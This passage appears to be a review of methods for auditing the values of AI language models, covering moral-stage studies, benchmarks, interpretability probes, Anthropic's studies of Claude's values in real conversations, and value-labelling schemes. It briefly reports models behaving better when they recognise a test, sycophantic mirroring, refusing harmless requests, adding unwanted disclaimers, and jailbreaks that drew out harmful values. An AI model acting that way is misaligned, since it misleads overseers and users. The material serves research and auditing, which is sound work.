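### Whether the reasons match the choices

A longer answer gives the auditor more evidence, because the model explains its verdict. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) criticize most moral tests for scoring only the verdict, which makes it impossible to tell whether a right answer came from sound inference or from a pattern in the training data that happened to produce it.

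In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons models give for their answers. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including one about Heinz, a man whose wife will die without a drug he cannot afford. Other models then sorted more than 600 answers into the six stages of moral development described by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. At the lowest stages people reason about punishment and self-interest, at stage 4 about law and social order, and at stages 5 and 6 about rights and universal principles.

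Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' answers. Only about a fifth of human adults are at those stages, and about half are at stage 4. The models' average stage barely changed from one dilemma to the next, and even an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 5.17. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They think the models learned in training to talk like moral philosophers without the moral development that such talk reflects in people.

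The researchers also checked whether the reasons fitted the choices. For most models they did, and the overall association was fairly strong (0.61, where 1 is perfect). In a few models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, lofty reasons tended to accompany choices that the researchers considered typical of stages 3 and 4.

This mismatch is their most interesting result, but it depends on assigning a stage to each choice, and Kohlberg's stages describe reasons. A person at stage 4 may tell Heinz not to steal the drug because theft is illegal, and a person at stage 5 may say the same out of respect for the chemist's rights. Without an independent way to match choices to stages, a mismatch may show only that the researchers expected a different answer.

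The high stages are also less surprising because companies train models to give answers that people approve of, and people approve of answers about dignity and rights. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their scale and the training may reward the same language, and that no humans checked the sorting. Three models agreed closely on the stages, but they might share a bias. When Elkins and Chun tried replacing their human readers with a model, it got 81% of the labels right but never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal.

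### A fault in the test

Low scores can also come from a bad test. MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025) consists of 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each one, experts in moral philosophy listed the points a good analysis should cover. Leading models' answers covered only 60–75% of these points. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the low scores are mostly due to flaws in the benchmark.

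Zhu and Lazar noticed that the philosophers had written checklists while the models had written essays, which naturally leave some things out. So they asked models to write checklists for 100 of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6's essays had scored 70.9 out of 100 against the human lists, and its checklists scored 89.0. GPT-5.4's score rose from 68.2 to 88.0.

They also found that 44% of the human lists broke MoReBench's own rule that the points should be general enough to apply to different answers. Rewriting those lists raised the models' original scores by an average of 18.4 points, which means that a large part of the apparent weakness in moral reasoning came from faults in the marking.

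Zhu and Lazar's claims about the benchmark are convincing, but their claims about the models are somewhat less so. LLaMA 3.2 3B, which is small enough to fit on a phone, scored 54.4 for its essays and 81.2 for its checklists. Either this small model has nearly as much knowledge of ethics as the best models, or a checklist can easily cover most of an expert's points. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a checklist demonstrates a model's knowledge, and that organising those points into a reasonable conclusion is a different skill.

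They also claim that the models' lists contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the human ones. GPT-5.4 was one of the two checks used to decide which points were unique, and it also came out best of the 11 models compared. That may be a coincidence, but a human judge would have made the result easier to trust.

The checklists do not measure which values a model favours. A model can list every consideration on both sides of a dilemma and still favour one side. An auditor who wants a value profile needs to know how the model weighs loyalty against honesty when it has to choose.

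### Answers and behaviour

A value profile would be most useful if it predicted what a model does when nobody is asking about its values. For example, a company deciding whether to let a model handle complaints cares about how the model rates a scene in a school play mainly as a clue to how it will treat customers.

Several studies have tested whether language models' questionnaire answers match their behaviour, and have mostly found a poor match. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in five tasks, on subjects such as stereotyping and sycophancy. The self-reported traits were stable, but they matched behaviour only about as often as chance in small and medium-sized models, and only sporadically in the largest ones. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' agreement with statements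 of preference to the choices they made in matching situations. For several traits, higher self-reported scores generally went with lower behavioural scores.

These questionnaires may work poorly on language models because psychologists designed them for people. To avoid this problem, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered all 300 items 30 times. The answers fell into five reliable groups, which is normally a sign of a good questionnaire.

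Then 151 people rated 2,500 samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the self-reports and those ratings was 0.09, so the self-reports accounted for less than 1% of the variation. They matched the ratings reasonably well only on verbosity, where the correlation was 0.40. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) puts the figure for people at about 0.47 when the questionnaire asks about a specific action.

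Contreras's study is the strongest of these because it tests the best excuse and shows that it fails. The study concerns habits of style and helpfulness, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect moral values to be different. Shen and colleagues, whose results *GYROval* also reports, found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between the weight models gave to a value and their ratings of the corresponding actions.

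*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) offers a good explanation of why self-reports fail. A model's answers about how it would behave predicted its behaviour somewhat (+0.24), but other models' answers about themselves predicted it better (+0.35). Asking about capable AI agents in general also worked about as well as asking about the model itself. The researchers conclude that models have a theory of how AI behaves but no knowledge of their own peculiarities. Frontier models were no better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

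A self-report that describes AI assistants in general is nearly useless for an audit, because a value profile is meant to show how one system differs from others. Such a self-report would look much the same whether or not the company had trained its model carefully.

*AI Psychometrics* (2026), by contrast, found that answers from GPT and LLaMA models passed most of the standard statistical tests of validity, and that newer models did better than their predecessors. But the models tested were old, and Contreras's questionnaire failed to predict behaviour even though it also had excellent internal statistics. Results also vary with the questionnaire. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes earlier work in which an anxiety test was acceptably reliable for six of 12 models, and a personality test was both reliable and valid for eight of 18.

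The better method is to observe what a model does, either in realistic tasks or in real conversations, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude. However, a model that recognised a task as a test might behave better than usual during the test.

### Moral concepts inside the model

If a model's answers are unreliable, an auditor might prefer to examine its internal workings. This is possible with open models, whose developers publish the billions of numbers that define them. As an open model processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record.

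In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for Haidt's foundations in the activations of 14 models. They gave the models about 200 scenes for each foundation, based on the vignettes Kirgis used. To find the direction for care in a given layer, they averaged the activations for the care scenes and subtracted the average for other scenes.

Suppose a model has only two numbers per layer, and they average (3, 1) for the care scenes and (1, 1) for the others. The difference is (2, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number. Rescaling the difference to length one gives the direction (1, 0). A new text with activations (2.5, 4) then scores 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5 for care. Real models have thousands of numbers per layer, but the calculation is the same.

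The researchers then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven models not yet trained as assistants, posts about a foundation scored higher on its direction than other posts. The models had therefore learned the distinctions from ordinary text. Later training strengthened some of these distinctions and weakened others, depending on the company that made the model. For example, it strengthened care in the smaller Llama model and weakened all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model.

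Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as highly separable, which is generous given the weakest results. If one post was about a foundation and another was not, using the direction to tell them apart would work more than 55% of the time in every case, compared with 50% for guessing. Some cases were clearly better than 55%.

The next experiment is more persuasive because it tests cause and effect. The researchers added a multiple of the care direction to a model's activations while it answered a moral questionnaire, and the model's care score rose. When they subtracted it, the score fell. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the score changed roughly in proportion to the multiple used.

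The researchers could also change the model's answers by pushing on smaller components. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. In one Llama model, the moral foundation of care split into features for physical suffering and others for emotional distress. Pushing on the ten features closest to a foundation usually changed the answers at least as much as pushing on its whole direction.

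So these models contain something that corresponds to care and affects their answers about it. But those answers came from questionnaires, including one on general values, and from a question about political ideology. Nobody measured whether strengthening care in a model made it treat users better, and the studies of behaviour give little reason to assume it would.

A model can also represent a value without favouring it. A good spam filter, for example, must contain some representation of fraud to detect it. The direction for loyalty shows that a model can distinguish loyalty from fairness, but the auditor still has to test the model on cases where the two conflict to learn which one it favours.

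### What the Llama audit measured

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) audited a single model in more detail without intervening in it. They gave it 54 moral prompts and recorded which of its neurons, the individual units in each layer, were most active. The Transluce platform supplied a short description, written by another AI system, of what each neuron responds to. The researchers counted a neuron as ethical if its description matched a fixed list of terms.

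In 31 of the prompts, a runaway trolley was about to kill five people, and somebody could save them, but one other person would die. The researchers varied the mechanism for diverting the trolley in 15 of these prompts and who the people were in the other 16. The remaining 23 prompts were other dilemmas, role-plays, policy questions and general questions about ethics.

About 5% of the active neurons had ethical descriptions, whatever the type of prompt. The most active of these neurons typically ranked third in trolley prompts but ninth in the others. High-ranking neurons and clusters of neurons often had descriptions related to the setting, such as levers. The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 trolley cases, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite answer in 11.

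Dasdan and colleagues warn that the 5% figure does not prove that ethics plays a small part in the model's answers. A few neurons could have a large effect, or the model could do its moral reasoning with neurons whose descriptions never mention ethics. A high rank does not prove influence either. An audit could establish how common ethical neurons are, how highly they rank, what the model answers, and whether those neurons cause the answer. Dasdan and colleagues distinguish these four questions and measured only the first three.

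Even those measurements are rough. Each prompt has only one recorded answer, so some of the 11 indefinite answers might have been definite on another try. Nobody checked the neuron descriptions against these prompts. A neuron labelled "levers" may be active simply because the question contains the word "lever".

The researchers' main hypothesis is that the vocabulary of a prompt determines which group of neurons dominates, and that the model then works out its answer within that frame. In the worst case, which they call the vocabulary trap, an incidental change of wording would alter the verdict even though the moral facts were the same. The reversals that Elkins and Chun found fit this hypothesis, but misreading the word "not" would also produce them. Distinguishing the two explanations would require changing only the incidental wording, finding a verdict that flips, and then suppressing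 the neurons that the new words had activated to see whether it flips back.

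## Observation: the values Claude expressed in real conversations

People ask chatbots for help with job applications or family quarrels far more often than they ask about trolley problems, and the answers favour some values over others even when nobody mentions values. *Values in the Wild* (2025), by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, was the first large attempt to record those values. It covers a week of real conversations with Claude.

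### What counts as a value

Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence an AI's response to a subjective question. A normative consideration concerns what is good or what somebody ought to do. Suppose a user complains that their job isn't the one they were hired for. If Claude suggests reshaping the role, the researchers would record "personal agency". If it suggests using the job to build new skills, they would record "professional growth". The researchers borrow from economics the idea that choices reveal preferences, so Claude doesn't have to use either phrase.

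The researchers judge only from patterns in the responses, not from the model's inner workings, so they avoid the dispute about whether an artefact can have values at all. They record expressed values, like those in questionnaire answers, but these come from work Claude was doing rather than from what it wrote about itself.

The definition also includes things that few people would call Claude's values. If a user asks for a prayer, "religious devotion" counts as a value because it guides the text. The researchers admit it is unclear whether Claude "holds" such a value in any sense, a doubt that would also apply to a human ghostwriter.

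### From 700,000 conversations to five groups

The researchers started with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from 18–25 February 2025, all from people on the free or Pro plans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the responses in 91% of them. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated how much subjective judgement each conversation required, on a scale from 1 (asking for the capital of France) to 4 (asking whether to become a vegetarian). The researchers kept the conversations rated 3 or 4, which left 308,210, or 44% of the sample.

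This filter was lenient. To illustrate the method, the researchers ran it on a public conversation from another dataset, in which somebody wants shorter product titles for plastic food. The filter classed the conversation as subjective, and the next step found helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence in it. Those terms reasonably describe a good answer, but an auditor looking for value judgements would learn little from them.

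In that next step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and listed the values in the assistant's messages, using one to four words for each, or wrote "none" if it found none. In separate prompts, the researchers asked which values the user had expressed, how Claude had responded to those values and what the task was. They counted both the values Claude stated and those it implied, but for privacy they counted only the values users stated outright. No person read the conversations. The analysis tool, Clio, discarded labels that came from only one or a few conversations and gave the researchers totals.

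This produced 3,307 different AI values. A program converted each value's label into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped labels with similar numbers. A language model then named the groups, and the researchers edited the names by hand. The first round gave 266 groups, and repeating the process on those gave 26, then five. The researchers had decided in advance to have five top-level groups, so that number is not a finding about Claude.

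| Group | Share of all value mentions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Getting things done well and efficiently |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Sound reasoning and reliable knowledge |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community and respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security and preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, self-expression and wellbeing |

Six people checked the prompts on conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the AI values in 79 of 80 conversations (98.8%) and the labels describing how Claude responded to the user in 90% of cases.

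The 98.8% figure comes from a lenient test. The reviewers thought about which values they would have named, then checked whether Claude's list covered them and whether its reasoning made sense. That is much easier to pass than a comparison of lists that a person and a model wrote separately. The researchers also did not measure how often two reviewers agreed, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

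### Telling a pattern from a coincidence

A common value will turn up alongside every common task, so the researchers needed to know which pairings were more frequent than chance would produce. They used a statistic called the adjusted residual:

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂))

- O is the number of conversations in which the value and the task occur together.
- E is the number expected if the two were unrelated.
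- p₁ and p₂ are the shares of conversations with the value and with the task.

In an invented sample of 10,000 conversations, a value appears in 500 (5%) and a task in 200 (2%). If the two were unrelated, the value would appear in about 5% of the 200 task conversations, so E is 10. If it actually appears in 40, the residual is (40 − 10) / √(10 × 0.95 × 0.98), or about 9.8.

If a value and a task are unrelated, the residual will usually fall between −2 and 2. But a researcher who tests 3,307 values against one task with the usual cut-off of 1.96 should expect about 165 false positives. Huang and colleagues therefore raised the cut-off to 4.33, and the residual in the invented case is well above that.

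A large residual means that chance is a poor explanation for a link, but it does not measure how strong the link is. Suppose the task were ten times as common, occurring in 2,000 conversations, and the value still appeared with it four times as often as expected, in 400 cases instead of 100. The residual would rise to about 34. The researchers nevertheless compare residuals across pairs, saying that "historical accuracy" is more strongly associated with analysing controversial historical events (24.55) than "creative collaboration" is with writing science fiction (20.73). That difference could simply reflect how many people asked about each.

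### What Claude favoured

The five most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the subjective conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Claude expressed about four values per conversation on average, and these five made up nearly a quarter of all mentions. Three quarters of the 3,307 values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time.

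The prompt may partly explain why helpfulness came first. Its opening instruction was to look for places where the assistant endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them. Given that instruction, it is almost surprising that the model labelled under a quarter of conversations with helpfulness. The researchers considered leaving out such routine values, but decided that this would give an incomplete picture of how the system behaves.

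The rarer values are more useful to an auditor because they depend heavily on the task. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" unusually often when giving relationship advice, "human agency" when discussing technology ethics, and "ethical marketing" when asked for marketing copy for beauty products. A company could read such a list and ask whether it wants its product to bring up boundaries when someone asks for relationship advice. It might never have thought to ask this if it had only tested the product on moral dilemmas written in advance.

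### Support, reframing and resistance

When users expressed values, Claude supported them about two thirds of the time. Across all conversations, the labelling model classified Claude's response as strong support in 28.2%, mild support in 14.5%, neutral acknowledgement in 9.6%, mild resistance in 2.4% and strong resistance in 3.0%. In another 6.6%, Claude reframed the user's values, accepting the concern but offering a different way to look at it. The remaining 35.7% contained no user values.

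Reframing was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships. Users who valued "self-improvement" or "physical attractiveness" tended to get responses that expressed "emotional validation". Strong resistance was associated with users who valued "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism" and who were usually trying to get harmful or explicit material. This category also included every conversation in which Claude refused a request at any point, so it measures refusals as well as disagreements about values.

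In supportive conversations where the user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one 20.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic. To find out, researchers would have to give Claude the same request with and without the user's value and compare the answers. They can't do that with records of past conversations.

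Claude was also more likely to state its values openly when it was resisting or reframing. The values it stated were mostly about honesty and harm, such as "intellectual honesty" and "harm prevention". A user whom Claude only ever helps may therefore never see it state its values.

The most practical result came from values that Anthropic did not want to see, including "sexual exploitation", "dominance" and "amorality". Most of these appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 conversations each. Certain tasks recurred in these conversations. The researchers suspected that users had found jailbreaks, and passed the patterns to Anthropic's safety teams. An advantage of observing a system in use is that it can reveal jailbreaks that nobody thought to test for.

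### When two models get different work

The researchers also compared three models. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users far more often than the two Sonnet models did, but people used it for different work. Academic writing made up 17% of its tasks and creative writing another 15%. The gap is quite different when similar tasks are compared.

| Strong resistance | Main sample (mostly 3.5 Sonnet) | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
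|---|---|---|---|
| All subjective conversations | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Huang and colleagues describe Opus as more "values-laden" and say that this persists when they control for the task. This holds for support in creative writing, where Opus strongly supported users in 58.7% of conversations, compared with 40.2% in the main sample. But Opus resisted less than the Sonnet models in both of the tasks they matched, so its high overall resistance rate may come largely from what people asked it to do.

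### Claude as judge, Anthropic as auditor

A Claude model labelled the values of other Claude models, and the researchers concede that it may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour. They chose it because there were many conversations to label and privacy had to be protected, and they suggest that Claude may understand the principles behind Claude's answers better than another judge would. Both effects are plausible, and a check on 80 conversations is too small to show which is bigger. Labelling the same public conversations with another company's model would be a cheap way to test how much the choice of judge affects the results.

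Anthropic also chose the baseline for judging the results. It trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the researchers take it as a sign of success that many of the values fit under those headings, such as "accessibility" under helpfulness and "child safety" under harmlessness. But nearly any respectable value would fit under one of the three, and the researchers did not say in advance which results would count as a failure, so this was a weak test. The jailbreak findings are more credible because Anthropic published them even though they were unflattering.

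Outsiders can download the list of values and their frequencies but not the conversations, so they can check the totals but not whether any label is correct. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs a lot of usage data and cannot be applied before a model's release, and they recommend it as a complement to laboratory tests. By the time an auditor has enough conversations to find a harmful pattern, some users will already have been exposed to it.

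### Newer models and twenty languages

Anthropic repeated the study with a better design in July 2026. *Claude's values across models and languages* covers 309,815 conversations, split equally across three newer models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339, and a Claude model marked each as present or absent in every conversation. They also controlled for the task, the topic and the user's values, which addresses much of the problem with the Opus comparison.

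They then looked for values that tended to occur together and reduced the 339 to four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution (producing a polished, confident result). A model's value profile is its average position on these axes. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference and warmth, with plenty of humour and encouragement. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and depth, and more often criticised users' work or warned them about risks they hadn't asked about.

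These differences are real but small. On the first axis, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution, a gap of 0.38. If each model's scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about 61% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four axes together explain only about 15% of the variation left after the controls.

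Anthropic is encouraged that the profiles match what its staff and users say about the models. The Decoder objects that agreement with the company's own descriptions is not an independent check. Users' comments are slightly better evidence, although some users may have read those descriptions first.

The values Claude expressed also varied by language, with the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different ideas of how good it is. Part of the variation could come from the labelling, if the model used for it labels ordinary politeness in Hindi as warmth. The researchers tested for such bias by translating 800 conversations into eight languages, but could not fully rule it out.

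Auditors also lack a baseline for judging this result. Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have, doesn't specify how they should vary between languages, so nobody can say whether extra warmth in Hindi is appropriate or a defect. Anthropic says it doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable or what causes it. It also suggests profiling a model's values before release as well as after, which would partly answer the complaint that the method comes too late.

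### Other companies' models

All of these results concern Claude. The closest comparison with other companies' models is a laboratory study based on the 2025 list of values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) drew 150,000 random pairs of values from that list and used language models to write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered about 300,000 such requests, and at least two of the models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of them.

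Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while Google's Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok emphasised efficiency. The differences were less clear for other values, such as social equity. But Claude models wrote about two thirds of the scenarios, and a Claude model identified the values in all the answers, so the finding that Claude puts ethics first needs an independent check. The scenarios were also built to force a conflict, so they don't show how often users of Gemini or Grok run into one.

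### Handing the judgement over

A list of the values Claude expressed doesn't show how the conversations affected users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied part of this in *Who's in Charge?*, using 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025. Among other things, they measured how often users let Claude make moral judgements for them. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations showed the severe form, in which a user systematically relies on Claude to decide what is right.

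The researchers detected no case in which a user had ended up with a value judgement that wasn't their own, but they say this doesn't mean there were none. Such a case would be visible only if the user noticed it and told Claude. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least moderate potential for distorting their beliefs, values or actions. A company that trained its model on those ratings could easily make the problem worse.

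The check of the labels was somewhat loose. The model's rating was within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe". A model that rated every conversation "mild" would have been within one level on all but the severe cases.

### The wording of the question

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude conversations, though the groups saw only totals. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports early results from a team at Oxford, which found that warm answers were associated with more positive users, and refusals with users who pushed back. It is unclear which influences which, since cheerful people may also draw warmer answers.

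The more important lesson for auditors is that the wording of a question can distort the tool's results. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. Anthropic withheld all the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories. The appendix also says that the tool's published accuracy figures came from questions about the topic of a conversation and should not be cited for questions about how the model behaved.

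The 2025 study allowed the answer "none", so it avoided the worst version of this problem, but its results also depended on the wording of the prompt. It found user values in about 45% of conversations with one prompt and 64% with another, mainly because the second prompt also included values the user had strongly implied.

Outsiders could try different wordings themselves if they had conversations to work with. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a public project that has pooled 24,521 conversations with 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, from users who consented. So far the project has studied what people use AI for, not the values in the answers. The prompts from the 2025 study are public, and *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) already uses a close copy of one, with a fixed list of 15 values. Applying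 the prompts to the pooled conversations, with judges from several companies, would give the first comparison of expressed values in real use that did not depend on a developer's own data.

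## Showing values to people: labels, charts and dashboards

Once auditors know which values a system favours, they have to present the result to people who took no part in the audit, and these people need different things. If the system is a lender's model, a developer needs to see which applicants it gets wrong, in enough detail to fix the problem. A manager choosing between two vendors needs to compare their products quickly. A regulator needs evidence that a product meets a minimum standard. A refused borrower needs an explanation of how the model treats people like them, preferably one that requires no knowledge of statistics.

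The AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, tried to serve all of these readers in *From Principles to Practice* (2020). The group proposed a label like the energy-efficiency stickers on fridges. It would grade an AI system from A to G on each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability.

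### From a value to a letter

The group called its method the VCIO model, after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. Transparency, for example, is a value too vague to check directly, so criteria define when a system fulfils it. One criterion is disclosure of where the data came from. Each criterion has indicators, which are questions such as "Is the data's origin documented?", and the observables are the possible answers. The best answer to this question is that the company logs all its training and operating data and tracks versions. The lower answers are, in descending order, logging by an intermediary such as a data supplier, only a summary of how the company uses data, and no logging.

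No criterion follows logically from a value, so somebody has to argue for each step. The group borrows the example of a lake where everybody wants good water quality. People who drink from the lake want less phosphate than people who fish there, because low phosphate is worse for the fish. The same phosphate level can therefore count as good or bad, depending on how people use the lake.

The group preferred to combine many answers into one letter by setting minimum requirements rather than by averaging, which would let a good result make up for a bad one. Water inspectors also use minimum requirements, so too much phosphate lowers the rating however good the salt level is. The group gave the example of a company that checks for bias and then ignores what it finds, which is no better than not checking. It acknowledged that a company that has reached a B has little reason to improve any single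 indicator further, because the label would not show it, and suggested adding a plus sign for such improvements.

The grades do not depend on how people use the system. A score that predicts reoffending gets the same letter grades whether a court uses it for parole decisions or to plan a prisoner's return to society. A separate risk matrix sets the grades each use requires, based on how much harm the system could do and how much people depend on its decisions. In the highest of the matrix's five risk classes, no algorithm should make the decision.

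### How VDE SPEC 90012 changed the scheme

Two years later VDE published a much more detailed version, VDE SPEC 90012, with contributors from companies such as Bosch, Siemens and SAP. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, reduced the six values to five, replacing justice with fairness and moving environmental sustainability under it. For the question about the data's origin, the grades are roughly as follows (E and F have no description):

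| Grade | What the company has documented |
|---|---|
| A | Structured datasheets with details of who collected the data, how they did it and how the data were handled |
| B | Structured datasheets with some details missing |
| C | Some of this information, but no structured datasheets |
| D | Only general information about the data's origin |
| G | Nothing |

The biggest change was to replace minimum requirements with averages. Each letter has a score, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. The auditor averages the scores of a criterion's indicators, rounds the result to a whole number and converts it back into a letter. In the standard's example, an A and a B average 0.5, which rounds up to 1, so the criterion gets a B. A lender would get this result for documentation if it had analysed its data thoroughly but left some details out of its datasheets. The auditor then averages the criteria in the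 same way to get the grade for transparency.

Some indicators can decide a criterion's grade on their own. A *negative anchor* is an indicator so important that a G on it gives the whole criterion a G. A *positive anchor* can give the whole criterion an A. For example, a company that can justify its claim to have no personal data in its dataset gets an A for protecting personal data, whatever its other answers. Auditors can also skip indicators that don't apply, such as questions about handing control to a human operator when the system has none.

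### What one letter hides

Averages allow a strength to cancel out a failure. Suppose one lender has perfect datasheets but has never analysed its data for bias. It gets an A and a G, which average to a D. Another lender does both jobs rather badly and gets two Ds, so its average is also a D. The two systems need quite different improvements, but a manager comparing the labels could not tell them apart.

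The privacy grade is more worrying, because a company can break the law and still get a C. The first of its three criteria is simply whether the organisation complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the only possible grades for that criterion are A and G. A company with a G there and an A on the other two criteria would score (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2, a C. Making compliance a negative anchor would not help, because anchors have no effect above the level of the criterion. The minimum-requirements method would have prevented this result if GDPR compliance had been one of the requirements for a C.

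Fairness also has three equally weighted criteria, two of which cover working conditions and the environment. Suppose the lender gets a D for fairness in development, a B for working conditions and a D for the environment. The average is 2.33, a C. If the lender raised its environmental grade to an A, with greener data centres and better recycling, the average would fall to 1.33 and its fairness grade would rise to a B without any change to its loan decisions.

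Even the criterion about development doesn't limit how much bias the system may show. Its indicators cover whether the company has defined fairness, chosen ways to measure it, looked for bias in the data and consulted the people affected. The lender could get an A for measuring its unequal false positive rates properly and publishing its methods. The AI Ethics Impact Group had warned that checks on processes alone invite "fig leaf behaviour" from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments.

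### The extension from Karlsruhe

Martin and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, added a level for principles between values and criteria, which makes the model VPCIO. Their diagrams form a tree of values. A reader can follow a branch from the value of well-being, for example, to the principle of enhancing autonomy, then to the criterion of enhancing human decision-making, and then to a question about whether the system encourages users to make decisions. The tree lets a reader see why an auditor is asking a question, which a letter grade cannot do. The tree of Claude's values was built in the opposite direction, from conversations up to general groups. A few principles belong to two values, because transparency, for instance, serves both justice and understanding.

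They also asked how many levels of the tree a failure should affect. In their fictional case, a robot that searches for radiation hazards gets a D for its security measures, which they treat as a failure because lives are at stake. The robot gets a B for well-being if the failure counts only against its own criterion, but a D if it counts at every level.

Martin and colleagues think the right choice depends on the use. They imagine a rescue robot that detects only 50% of people of colour but 95% of other people, and they argue that such a failure should carry through to the rating on the label. For an app that swaps faces in photos for fun, they think it might be enough to disclose that it works less well for people of colour. This is sensible, but it makes labels harder to compare. Two products could both have a B for justice under different rules, and a buyer would have to know the rules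 to see the difference.

### Charts, curves and maps

Developers and managers usually need more detail than a letter can give. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, list several toolkits for data scientists, including FairVis, which is designed to find bias against people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose that a lender has equal numbers of reliable borrowers among younger men, younger women, older men and older women. It wrongly refuses 5% of the younger men and older women, but 15% of the younger women and older men. A chart by sex or by age would show 10% for each group, so the difference would appear only in a chart of all four subgroups.

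Fairlearn, another toolkit on the list, can compare several models on the same measures. It could show a manager at the lender, who has to choose between two models, that the present one misses 280 defaulters, while the alternative with equal false positive rates and the same precision misses 505.

A trade-off curve shows the options between them. The figures below follow from the fairness identity if the lender keeps precision at 80% and changes only how many applicants it flags in the first group.

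| Extra defaulters missed | Reliable borrowers wrongly refused in the first group | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 11.25 points |
| 75 | 11.25% | 7.5 points |
| 150 | 7.5% | 3.75 points |
| 225 | 3.75% | 0 |

Each step spares about 19 reliable borrowers and misses 75 more defaulters, or about four defaulters for each borrower spared. The points lie on a straight line because precision is constant. In a real model, precision would change with the cut-off and the line would bend, so a manager could look for the point where further gains in fairness mean missing many more defaulters. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) note in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that other researchers have visualized the trade-off between fairness and accuracy to help designers adjust their models.

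A map sometimes works better than a chart. *FairVizARD* (2025) uses one to show how algorithms for matching taxis with passengers serve different parts of Manhattan. One user had already examined a dashboard of numbers, but noticed only on the map that one algorithm underserved Inwood and Harlem, where more people of colour live. This is an anecdote, and the user knew the city; someone who didn't might have seen only that some areas had fewer taxis.

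### Whether people understand them

Verheyden and colleagues tested this with FairAware, a dashboard they designed with human resources experts. It shows how fair an algorithm is when it recommends vacancies to job seekers, using four measures and an overall score that users can weight. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built biases into the data, so they knew the right answers. They recruited 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers online, who spent about 17 minutes on the tasks.

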